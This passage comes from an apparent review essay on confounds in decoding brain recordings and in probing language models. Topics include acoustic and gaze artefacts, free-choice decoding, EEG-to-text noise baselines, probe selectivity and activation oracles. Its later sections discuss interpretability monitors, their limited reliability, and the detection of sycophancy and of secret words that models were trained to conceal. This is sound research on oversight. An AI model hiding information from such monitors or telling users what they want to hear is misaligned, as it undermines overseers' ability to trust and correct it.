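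The researchers then sorted the pictures into new, meaningless categories. Every type of decoder they tried could still identify these "pseudocategories" when tested on pictures it had already seen. With such a test, a researcher could claim to have decoded almost any distinction, even one based on extrasensory perception, which is the paper's example. The remedy is to hold out whole pictures, so that the decoder has to recognise the category in a picture it has not seen.

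### The sound of the voice

Speech decoders often use high-gamma activity, the electrical signal between roughly 60 and 250 cycles per second, because it follows the firing of nearby neurons. The pitch of the human voice falls in nearly the same range. When a person speaks, vibrations travel through the skull and shake the electrodes, cables and connectors, some of which turn the shaking into small voltages. These voltages can appear even on an input pin with no electrode attached. A decoder trained on such a recording may partly be decoding the sound of the person's voice instead of their brain activity.

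Roussel and colleagues (2020), in *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals*, found brain recordings that closely tracked the sounds people were making or hearing. Peterson, Vissani and colleagues (2024), in *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts*, report that the problem affected data from three of the five centres Roussel's team examined.

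Real neural activity also rises when people speak, so a correlation with the sound proves nothing by itself. The test that Roussel and colleagues devised relies on matching frequencies. They split the sound and the neural signal into narrow frequency bands and compute r(i, j), the correlation over time between the strength of the sound in band i and the strength of the neural signal in band j. The contamination index is the average correlation between matching bands:

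index = (1/n) Σ r(i, i).

Vibrations at 120 cycles per second produce voltages at the same frequency, so contamination should especially raise the correlations between matching frequency bands. But neural activity tends to rise across the whole high-gamma range at once. With three bands, contamination might give correlations of 0.6 between matching bands and 0.2 between the others, for an index of 0.6. If neural activity explains all the correlations, all nine might be 0.4, for an index of 0.4.

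To judge whether an index is unusually high, researchers repeatedly shuffle the rows and columns of the correlation table and recompute the index. In the contaminated example, the shuffled values average 0.33, well below 0.6, while in the other example shuffling changes nothing. In *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding*, Duraivel, Rahimpour and colleagues (2023) checked their recordings for contamination by sound. They found it in only one of four patients, and only above 200 cycles per second, outside the 70 to 150 range their decoder used.

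*Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* (Angrick, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with ALS who spoke six command words, and a system that turned his brain activity into synthetic speech. Listeners identified the synthesized words correctly 80% of the time. One electrode, channel 46, did show signs of contamination in the range the researchers needed, on three recording days. After they replaced its signal with the average of its neighbours', their contamination test no longer found a problem.

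Angrick and colleagues concluded that no sound had interfered with the remaining recordings. That is a little too strong, because their test may have missed a weak effect. They also used a stricter threshold to account for the large number of comparisons. This usually guards against false discoveries, but here a discovery would count against the decoder, so a strict threshold favours the researchers by making interference harder to detect.

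Some studies rely on control electrodes instead. Wandelt and colleagues argue that sound didn't inflate their results for words spoken aloud, because contamination would probably have affected every channel and they could not decode anything from the somatosensory cortex. But Peterson and colleagues report that contamination varies greatly between channels in the same patient, with no clear spatial pattern, so its absence from one channel is only modest evidence that a channel elsewhere is clean. This problem doesn't affect Wandelt and colleagues' main result, which is about inner speech, because inner speech makes no sound.

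The variation between channels also makes it risky to clean recordings by the common method of subtracting the average of all channels from each one. If one of ten channels has an artefact of size 10, subtracting the average leaves 9 in that channel and puts −1 in each of the nine clean ones. Peterson and colleagues instead look for the combination of channels whose rhythm best follows the recorded voice, and remove only that.

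### Movement and gaze

Small movements are harder to rule out, because people and animals make them while they think. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, filmed mice making decisions about sights or sounds while imaging activity across the surface of the cortex. They built a model that predicted this activity from task events and the animals' movements, then scrambled each group of variables in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. Movements that the task did not require, such as whisking, explained much more of the trial-to-trial variation in activity than the task did.

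Many of these movements tend to happen at particular points in a trial. If a mouse shifts its weight whenever it is about to choose the left side, a decoder can predict the choice from activity related to the shift. Researchers can film the animal and check whether the neural activity still predicts the choice once they account for movement. But this may also remove activity related to the decision, because the mouse might shift its weight as a result of deciding.

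Signals from eye movements can be mistaken for a decoded memory. In *Eye movement-related confounds in neural decoding of visual working memory representations*, Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018) asked people to hold a tilted pattern in mind while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. Their planned analysis seemed to reveal the remembered pattern, but the eye-tracking data showed that people's gaze had shifted systematically depending on what they were remembering. The decoder could have been picking up eye position, or the resulting change in visual input, instead of the memory.

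As a remedy, they trained the decoder on separate recordings in which people saw similar patterns under conditions designed to avoid such eye movements. A decoder can't learn to use eye movements that are absent from its training data. But it may miss a memory that the brain stores differently from a perception, so successful decoding is more informative than a failure to decode.

Eye tracking can rule out gaze as the decoded signal only if researchers compare gaze between conditions. In the dispute about the 40 objects, Palazzo and colleagues criticised the other group for not tracking gaze. Their own tracker had helped them discard trials in which people looked away from the screen, which shows that people saw the pictures but not that they looked at canoes and pandas in the same way. Lebedev objects to the null-space result on similar grounds, since monkeys can also direct their eyes and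 attention differently before and during a reach.

### Shortcuts in probing datasets

The confounds in probing a language model come from the text, since the model has no skin, voice or eyes and its hidden states do not drift. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model plans to refuse a request before it writes the first word of its answer. They take requests that it refuses from a collection of harmful prompts and requests that it answers from a collection of ordinary questions. The two sets will probably differ in topic, length and phrasing, and perhaps in details such as punctuation. A probe could use these differences to separate the sets perfectly without detecting any plan to refuse.

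*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes meant to detect harmful requests. The probes did well on data like their training data but much worse on data from elsewhere. They seemed to rely on trigger words and on how the instructions were phrased, and simple methods that only counted short sequences of words did about as well as the probes.

An irrelevant word can be mistaken for a model's knowledge. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues studied unsupervised methods, which search a model's hidden states for its knowledge without using labels. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the methods often separated the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive. A probe trained on labels would have avoided this error because the added word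 didn't predict whether a review was positive, but the unsupervised methods looked for any prominent difference.

Researchers can adapt the relabelling test to a probe. Suppose a dataset has 20 prompt templates, such as "Write a guide to …", with 50 prompts each. The model refuses nearly all prompts from ten templates and answers nearly all prompts from the other ten. A probe predicts refusal with 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same templates.

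1. Divide the 20 templates at random into two groups, A and B, with five "refusal" templates and five "answer" templates in each.
2. Train the same kind of probe, at the same layer and token position, to predict the group.
3. Test it on held-out prompts from the same templates, and repeat with other random divisions.
4. Train the original probe again without some of the templates, and test whether it predicts refusal on those.

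If the probe also identifies the meaningless groups with 98% accuracy, the original 98% is no evidence that it detected a coming refusal. This result doesn't show that the original probe used the templates, because hidden states usually carry so much information about the prompt that many probes can identify the groups. The fourth step is therefore essential for testing whether it did. If accuracy on new templates falls to 60%, most of the apparent success came from recognising templates. If it stays at 98%, templates are a much less likely explanation.

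New templates can still share a confound with the old ones, just as two EEG runs can follow the same order. If refused requests are about 30 tokens long and answered ones about 12, the probe reads hidden states at different token positions for the two groups. It might then predict refusal from position, much as the EEG decoders used the time since the start of a run. Researchers can match the lengths, or include both short and long prompts for each outcome. They can also control for the source of the text, for instance by training on prompts from one collection and testing on another.

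Repeated prompts are a more serious problem for language models than repeated pictures are for EEG. Two EEG responses to the same picture differ, but a model given the same first line of a couplet has nearly the same hidden state at the line break each time. If a researcher samples the second line 20 times and 15 of the samples end in *night*, the dataset contains 20 near-copies of one state. A probe trained on some of these copies can memorize the most common ending and predict it for the rest. All samples from one prompt therefore belong on the same side of the train-test split.

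Topic is the hardest confound to remove, because a model may choose what to write partly based on the topic. Researchers can compare prompts that differ as little as possible. "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" have the same template and nearly the same meaning, but they require different rhymes. A probe that predicts the different endings can't be relying on the template and is unlikely to be relying on the topic, but it could still be detecting the last word of the prompt.

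## Can a choice be decoded before a person makes it?

In most of the experiments so far, a cue on a screen told participants what to do, so a decoder could succeed by reading the cue. Free-choice experiments have no such cue, and the best known of them found a signal several seconds before people thought they had decided. But a person's earlier choices can help predict the next one, and the way researchers line up their recordings can make noise look like a growing intention.

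### Seven seconds before the decision

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by a few seconds. Participants watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and in 88.6% of cases they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

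The researchers trained decoders on activity in small spheres of brain tissue, one sphere at a time, at each point in time. They could predict the side before the reported decision from two regions, the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain and part of the parietal cortex. The frontopolar signal appeared seven seconds before the reported decision, and because fMRI lags behind neural activity, the activity itself may have come up to ten seconds before. Accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

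The researchers tested 36 people, scanned 14 and analysed data from 12, according to *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017), a dissertation that includes the study. People qualified only if their left and right presses differed by less than 30% of the total, so someone with 20 right presses and 12 left ones would pass. The researchers didn't ask participants to balance their presses, because that would have encouraged planning.

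Each participant did ten five-minute runs, with only about ten presses per run. For each run, the decoder received one pattern averaged over the left presses and another averaged over the right presses. The researchers cross-validated it by holding out one run at a time. The 60% is the accuracy for averages of about five presses. Averaging reduces noise, so the accuracy for a single press would probably be lower.

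The effect has appeared again, at least in studies by the same research group. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached 57% accuracy (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*). In another study, participants chose between adding and subtracting two numbers, and accuracy was again about 60%, about four seconds before the choice.

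### Predicting when, and predicting which

*Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) used much more precise recordings from 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The patients watched a clock hand, pressed a key whenever they felt like it, and reported where the hand had been when they first felt the urge. The reported urge came an average of 193 milliseconds before the press. A decoder using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, was over 80% accurate 700 milliseconds before the reported urge.

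This figure is much higher than 60%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the decoder had a different task. It distinguished activity shortly before the urge from activity a second or two earlier. It could therefore detect that a press was coming, but the patients always used the same finger, so there was no choice of hand to predict. Only three other patients chose between hands. The decoder predicted their choices well above chance, but the data came from just 83 units.

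A brain recording can show that a movement is coming before it shows which option the person will choose. In a conference abstract, Jeay-Bizot (2023) describes electrical activity on the scalp that began at least a second before spontaneous presses, but a decoder could not predict which option people would choose until very close to the movement. This doesn't contradict the 2008 result, because scalp electrodes may miss the fine patterns that fMRI can detect.

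### What the last choice gives away

People are bad at being random. Suppose someone switches sides on 60% of trials. A predictor that knows only the last press, and always guesses the other side, will be right 60% of the time. A decoder could do this too if the last press left a trace in the brain. If it reads the last press correctly with probability a, and the person switches with probability s, its accuracy on the next press is

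as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

With s = 0.6, a perfect reading gives 60%, and a reading that is right 80% of the time gives 56%.

In *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) repeated the button task with 20 students and no scanner. In the 12 who met the original study's rule for balance, the previous press alone predicted the next with 61.6% accuracy. Among all 19 students with usable data, accuracy was 55.4%, which was not reliably above chance. In a task where students chose between adding and subtracting, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

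Choosing balanced participants doesn't remove the problem. Someone who strictly alternates between left and right chooses each side equally often, but each choice can be predicted from the one before. Selecting for balance may even make the problem worse, because people who avoid repeating themselves tend to end up with balanced totals. Giving the decoder equal numbers of left and right presses doesn't help either, since each press still tends to follow one on the other side.

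The original group then analysed its own participants' choices in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013). People had switched choices on about 65% of trials in the button experiment and 60% in the arithmetic one, and the last choice predicted the next with 64% and 62% accuracy. The paper describes the sequences as close to random, with an entropy of about 0.95 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. But choices with entropy this high can still be predicted better than chance. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and always betting on heads wins 60% of the time.

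Allefeld and colleagues also caution against comparing these figures directly with the accuracy of the brain decoder, which classified averages, and they proposed a better test. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reports that test, which repeated the same analysis with each trial labelled by the previous choice. If the decoder had been picking up a trace of the last press, it should have done much better with these labels. At a switching rate of 65%, the previous press was on the right for 65% of left presses and 35% of right presses. The averages for left and right would therefore differ by only 30% of the full trace, whereas grouping trials by the previous press would recover all of it. But the analysis found nothing with the new labels, and the original labels did significantly better.

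This is good evidence that the signal is not simply left over from the last press. The group's other arguments are weaker. One is that the signal grew with time since the last press, whereas a fading trace should shrink. Lages and Jaworska had already replied that people time their own presses and often wait only briefly, so the period just before a press can still contain activity from the one before. Soon and colleagues also argue that the decoder would have to read the last press with extreme precision. By the formula above, 60% accuracy at a switching rate of 65% requires reading it correctly 83% of the time, but the formula applies to single presses, not averages.

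Relabelling also doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation, that a participant might think "right next time" soon after pressing left and report a decision only when they act on it. Lages and Jaworska consider this a plausible strategy, although it goes against the instructions. In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told people when to choose, and the choice could be decoded from the frontopolar cortex as soon as they consciously made it. So a signal there could reflect a conscious leaning that the participant didn't count as a decision.

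### How noise can look like a build-up

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke discovered that a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, precedes spontaneous movements by a second or more. Benjamin Libet later found that it starts at least 300 milliseconds before people report an urge to move, and many concluded that the brain decides before the person knows it. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes that the brain has not yet decided anything when the readiness potential starts.

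In their model, activity x changes in each small time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt,

and the person moves when x reaches a threshold. I is a constant push, because participants know they are supposed to press eventually. The leak, k, pulls x back down, ξ is random noise, and c sets the size of the noise. The fitted values were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would settle at I/k = 0.22 and the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1, so an ordinary fluctuation is enough to cross the threshold.

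Suppose a researcher now averages many trials backwards from the moment of crossing. The average at that moment is 0.298 because the researcher chose moments when x had that value. The leak shrinks any deviation in x by about 39% per second, and the same correlation holds backwards in time, so the average is about 0.27 one second before the crossing and about 0.25 two seconds before. These figures ignore the condition that x had not crossed earlier, which lowers the curve somewhat. Plotted forwards, the average climbs smoothly towards the movement, although x was only drifting. Averages around randomly chosen moments would be flat.

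Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long people waited before pressing. With the same settings, it reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly (r² = 0.96). They also looked for fluctuations that had not led to a spontaneous press. While people waited, they sometimes heard a click, which was the signal to press at once. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of these responses than for the slowest third. People couldn't predict the click, so they couldn't have been preparing for it. The activity must have been close to the threshold by chance, or for some other reason unrelated to the click.

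The same argument applies to the single-neuron recordings. Fried and colleagues aligned them to the reported urge, and every trial ended in a press. If similar rises in activity often fade without a movement, a decoder could distinguish late activity from early activity in these trials and still give frequent false alarms in daily use.

The left-or-right result is harder to explain this way. The model has one button and accounts for when people press it, not which side they choose. A second process that drifts between left and right could be added, but with the fitted leak, only 3% of a deviation remains after seven seconds, so the fluctuations would have to be much slower to explain the result.

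### Objections and newer evidence

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, stress that the decision in the model depends on the constant input as well as on noise. Without that input, the fitted threshold would be three standard deviations above the resting level, and people would rarely move. Schurger and colleagues say that they showed only that the readiness potential could come from spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

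Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative than before they acted on instruction. The basic model could reproduce this pattern only if its noise shrank before the action, which suggests some consistent process of preparation. The model's noise was also too simple, so Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced it with noise that is correlated over time, as real neural noise is.

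Interrupting people avoids the alignment problem, because the researcher picks the moment. *Probing for intentions* (2025) asked people at such moments whether they were preparing to move. The readiness potential did not differ between those who said yes and those who said no, although their behaviour suggested that they could tell whether they were preparing. This counts against the traditional reading that the potential results from an unconscious decision to move, since it should then have been larger when people said yes. Simulations with a drifting accumulator could reproduce the result.

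Recordings from inside the brain have not settled whether a choice can be decoded before a person makes it. Fried's 2022 review of studies with implanted electrodes, *Neurons as will and representation*, attributes the experience of acting voluntarily to earlier activity in frontal and parietal areas. If so, this activity should precede the reported urge to act, whether it reflects a completed decision or only the lead-up to one. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, report predicting actions several seconds ahead, but a mouse can't say when it decided. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, still describe the timing of the decision as an open debate.

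### A bias or a commitment

Early activity might shift the odds of a choice without fixing it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this kind of bias from a commitment. A decoder would score 60% if early activity made one side 60% likely on every trial. It would also score 60% if people had fully committed on a fifth of trials and the activity on the rest carried no information about the choice, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the 2008 study, acknowledged in a press release carried by the German science news service idw that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made."

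A better test is to let people change their choice after the decoder has predicted it. Researchers could run the decoder live, wait until it predicts "left" with confidence, and then give the participant a chance to switch. If many people then press right, the early signal was at most a bias or a plan they could still revise. If the signal changes to "right" before they press, it follows their current leaning. People have committed to a choice once they no longer switch, even when they have a reason to.

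The closest thing to a signal of commitment comes just before a movement, when activity becomes stronger on the side of the brain opposite the hand. Schurger and colleagues cite earlier work in which this difference between the two sides reached a critical level only when people moved, not when they prepared a movement and then stopped it. They place the decision at the moment the difference reaches that level, about 150 milliseconds before the press.

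The test is easier to run on a language model, because repeated samples from one prompt all start from the same hidden state. If 60 of 100 randomly sampled second lines end in *night* and 40 in *light*, no probe on that state can predict more than 60 of the endings. The state contains a bias towards *night*, and a probe that gives *night* a probability of 60% has measured that bias correctly. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, all 100 lines will be identical, and a slight bias towards one ending will look like a commitment to it.

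To find out when the ending becomes fixed, researchers can sample new continuations after each word of one of the lines. *Night* might end 60% of them at the line break, 65% after *and hoped that*, and 97% after *dawn*. They can also examine lines that seemed likely to end in *night* but ended in *light*. If the probe switches to *light* soon after an unexpected word, it is tracking the model's most likely ending at that point. If it still predicts *night* just before the model writes *light*, it is detecting something that doesn't determine the ending.

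Choice history is a confound when a model makes several choices in the same text, such as a list of coin flips, because the earlier choices are part of the input to the later ones. Separate samples don't have this problem, because the model generates each one independently.

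## When does the decoder supply the answer itself?

A decoder can be right because of what it knew before it received any recording. Many speech decoders combine evidence from the brain with a language model's estimate of how likely each word is in its context. For a word w and a brain signal x, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) · P(w),

where P(x | w) measures how well the signal fits the word and P(w) is the language model's estimate. Suppose a decoder has written "a cup of", and the next stretch of signal fits *key* ten times better than *tea*. If the language model gives *tea* a probability of 0.3 and *key* a probability of 0.001, the decoder still prefers *tea* by 30 to 1. This usually corrects mistakes. But if the signal fits every word equally well, the decoder writes whatever the language model rates as likely, and the text is just as fluent. Zhang, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Imagined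 Speech Brain–Computer Interface*, a review of 103 studies, note that this makes systems that produce text or speech harder to validate.

### Sentences from random numbers

A common design for turning EEG into text uses one network to process the EEG recorded while a person reads each word, and a pretrained language model, BART, to write a sentence from the result. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this design on recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, during testing, during both or during neither. They also scored each version with and without teacher forcing, which gives the system the correct previous words at every step. The scores below are BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

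| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| noise | noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Training and testing on noise shows how well the system can do without brain data. This is a better baseline than testing an EEG-trained system on noise, since that system might do badly only because it has never seen such input. Here the system did slightly better when trained and tested on noise than when trained and tested on EEG. Of the two other language models that Jo and colleagues tried, T5 did a little better with EEG than with noise when it had to write on its own (16.6 against 15.5), but the gap shrank to half a point on a second mix of recordings.

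Teacher forcing raises the scores because a language model can often predict the next word when given the correct preceding words. After "the film is neither good nor", *bad* is easy to predict. Jo and colleagues describe the gain as at least threefold, but on BLEU-1 it ranged from about 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold for systems trained and tested on EEG.

Without teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct previous words, the systems often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a review of a mediocre film, the EEG-trained system wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise-trained one described a degree from the University of Virginia. These biographies probably came from the Wikipedia articles in the training data. With teacher forcing, both systems produced the same garbled review, word for word. Without teacher forcing, the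 EEG-trained system had a word error rate of 108%, worse than the 100% it would have scored by writing nothing.

The paper on the DeWave system justifies teacher forcing on the grounds that one early mistake can otherwise spoil the rest of a sentence. Testing word recognition this way would be reasonable if the decoder did better with EEG than with noise.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison with eight models on the same kind of reading data, and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They attributed much of this to the data, because EEG changes between sessions and the older recordings did not repeat sentences across sessions. They therefore made new recordings over eight days, in which people read each sentence and then silently recalled it, 4 or 16 times in total. They also had the models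 predict each sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the sentence's meaning) instead of its text. The predictions' correlation with the correct embedding was 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

A correlation of 0.17 falls far short of decoding readable sentences, though Zhang and colleagues regard the result as evidence that EEG-to-text is feasible. When they returned to scoring generated text, the difference between EEG and noise became less clear. Oddly, for all eight models, the noise score on the new data matches the noise score on the old data to two decimal places, although the sentences are different. If the researchers reused the old scores, they have not shown how noise would score on the new sentences.

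The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but the same sentences recurred across sessions. Unless Zhang and colleagues also held out whole sentences, a model could recognise the neural response to a sentence from its training data without decoding any language, much as EEG decoders can recognise familiar pictures. Their analysis suggests that any language signal is weak. Recordings were more alike if they came from the same person, and even more alike if they came from the same day, but recalling the same sentence made only a small additional difference.

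### A language model that cannot count

The speech implants that Kunz and colleagues studied also use a language model, so the researchers had to check whether the decoded words came from the participant's brain activity or from the model. For sentences that participants had to say in their heads, they scored the decoder's output against both the correct targets and shuffled ones. Shuffled targets are just as fluent, so shuffling would make no difference if fluency explained the decoder's success. The error rates were significantly lower with the correct targets. Kunz and colleagues caution that the shuffled error rate can exceed 100%, so a lower rate shows that the output is related to the target, not that it is useful.

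This check needs a known target, which private inner speech lacks, so Kunz and colleagues chose a task in which they could predict the pattern of the words. T15 and T16 saw a grid of 100 coloured shapes and had to count the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind and colour. Nobody told them to count in words, but the other shapes were meant to make it hard to keep track otherwise.

The usual language model would have undermined the experiment because it could have turned a few vague signals into a rising count. It predicts each word partly from the four before it, and in ordinary text *four* often follows *one two three*. Kunz and colleagues replaced it with a model that contained only number words and treated each one independently, so an output of *six* did not make *seven* any more likely. The decoded numbers still rose during the trials, with a slope of 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16. Perfect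 decoding of someone counting one by one would give a slope of 1.

The new language model turned any activity into numbers. If the decoder tended to produce sounds like *-teen* late in a long recording, the numbers would rise even if nobody was counting. To test for this, the researchers joined ordinary inner-speech sentences in groups of three, to match the length of the counting trials, and decoded them in the same way. They repeated this 1,000 times with different combinations and found no rise. This is a good control, although a slow change within one long trial might not show up in three short recordings joined together.

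They also decoded the trials with the usual large-vocabulary language model, which could output any word. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per counting trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with 0 and 0.09 for ordinary sentences. Someone counting to at least ten would have said many more, so the decoder missed most of the count. But together the two analyses make it hard to attribute the number words to the language model.

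### What a simple probe can memorise

A linear probe contains no language model, but it can still learn answers that the hidden state does not contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how easily this happens. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or something else. In the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that *dog* might always be a 7 and *run* always a 2. Nothing in the language model's training teaches it these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

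Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is more informative, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, were not selective, and that the layer with the best accuracy was not the one with the best selectivity.

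A linear probe can be large enough to memorize a lookup table, although researchers often prefer linear probes because they seem too simple to compute much of the answer themselves. If a hidden state has 4,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the probe has 400 million weights. For the couplets, a researcher could test whether the probe can memorize word pairs by giving each word that ends a first line a random partner, such as *carpet* for *fright*, and training the probe to predict the partner from the state at the line break. If the probe then predicts *carpet* for new lines that end in *fright*, it could have learned to pair *fright* with *night* in the same way.

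A highly selective probe can still supply the answer itself, because a control task detects memorising but not calculating. In the counting-in-twos example, a probe could learn to add eight to the current number. It would fail on random labels and so look selective, even though it had calculated the 14 itself.

Researchers vary in how carefully they check whether a probe is supplying the answer itself. Some also train their probes on networks with random weights, as a baseline. But Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, scored one of their comparison probes on its own training data, and warn that the probe may have memorised the answers.

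### Asking a language model to read hidden states

Some newer tools use a whole language model as the probe and produce sentences instead of labels. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One kind is the activation oracle, which answers questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a question preceded by placeholder tokens, and after the second layer they add a recorded state v to the state h at each placeholder:

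h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The copy is then trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's instructions or about properties of a text, such as whether a review is positive. Others are requests for the words just before or after the point where the state was recorded.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model. The verbalizer describes a hidden state in words, and the reconstructor approximates that state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that keep the squared difference between the original and reconstructed states small. The reconstructed states captured 60–80% of the variance. Nobody has to label the states, so the descriptions can include things that researchers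 would not have thought to ask about.

Both tools can give a correct answer without decoding anything interesting from the state. They may recover the prompt's text and work out the answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. An oracle trained to predict nearby words gets a lot of practice at this. Like any language model, the tools may also answer from their own knowledge.

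### Taking the state away

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested older tools of this kind on facts such as a country's currency. The better tool, which was trained, read the hidden states of a model that had processed the country's name. An ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions from the text alone. Over six kinds of fact, both averaged 64% with Llama, while with Ministral the tool averaged 61% and the copy 68%.

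This shows that the questions were a poor test, but it doesn't show that the tool was recovering the text. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to rebuild the prompt from the hidden states, and gave an ordinary copy of Llama only the rebuilt prompt. Llama scored 82% on currencies, compared with the tool's 79%, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with the tool's 84%. The states evidently contained enough of the prompt to explain most of the tool's success.

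To test whether the tools use their own knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a model on invented people with invented tastes and nationalities. Tools that had not been trained on these facts scored zero. After the researchers trained a tool on the same facts, it answered 15–33% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. It still answered 12–45% correctly when given hidden states from a model that had not been trained on them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each topic had at most ten possible answers. But the tool did about as well whether or not the model it was reading had been trained on the facts, which suggests that it recognised the names and supplied the facts itself.

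Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to find out what Qwen3, a Chinese model, was leaving out when it answered questions on politically sensitive subjects. They also ran the oracle without any hidden states, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square it sometimes revealed more that way. The oracle was itself a version of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts, and its extra training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them.

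The researchers also compared identical words in different contexts. One version of a problem gave all the information needed to solve it, and the other left something out. They took 54 neutral phrases that could occur in the model's reasoning about either version, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. For 53 of the phrases, it gave the same answer for both versions. Research on plans would do well to copy this design, because the oracle can't succeed by reading the phrase alone. The oracle's failure is harder to interpret, since the hidden states at those words may not have encoded that information was missing. A trained probe could have helped check whether they did.

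Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results reflect how researchers score the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to say "No" to everything. On one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, an oracle was 50% accurate, no better than chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.83. Scoring can't fully explain the weak result that Jakkli and colleagues got on a similar task, because their 0.60 was already an AUC. That figure is imprecise, though, because it came from only 20 prompts.

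Bauer and colleagues also built training questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its hidden states. This and other changes improved the oracle, but it still often invented details.

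### Secrets and mismatched states

The best evidence that oracles do read hidden states comes from a test by Karvonen and colleagues on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, and the oracle came from the original model, which had never learned the secret. So neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge should have revealed the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

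We can infer less from an oracle's failure to report something. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's own secret word.

Even when the tool outputs the correct word, we need to check how often it outputs that word anyway. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the tool to a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own word, and counts how often each word appears in descriptions of the other models. These errors were rare except for generic words such as *book* and *song*. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *book* appeared in 40% of the descriptions of other models.

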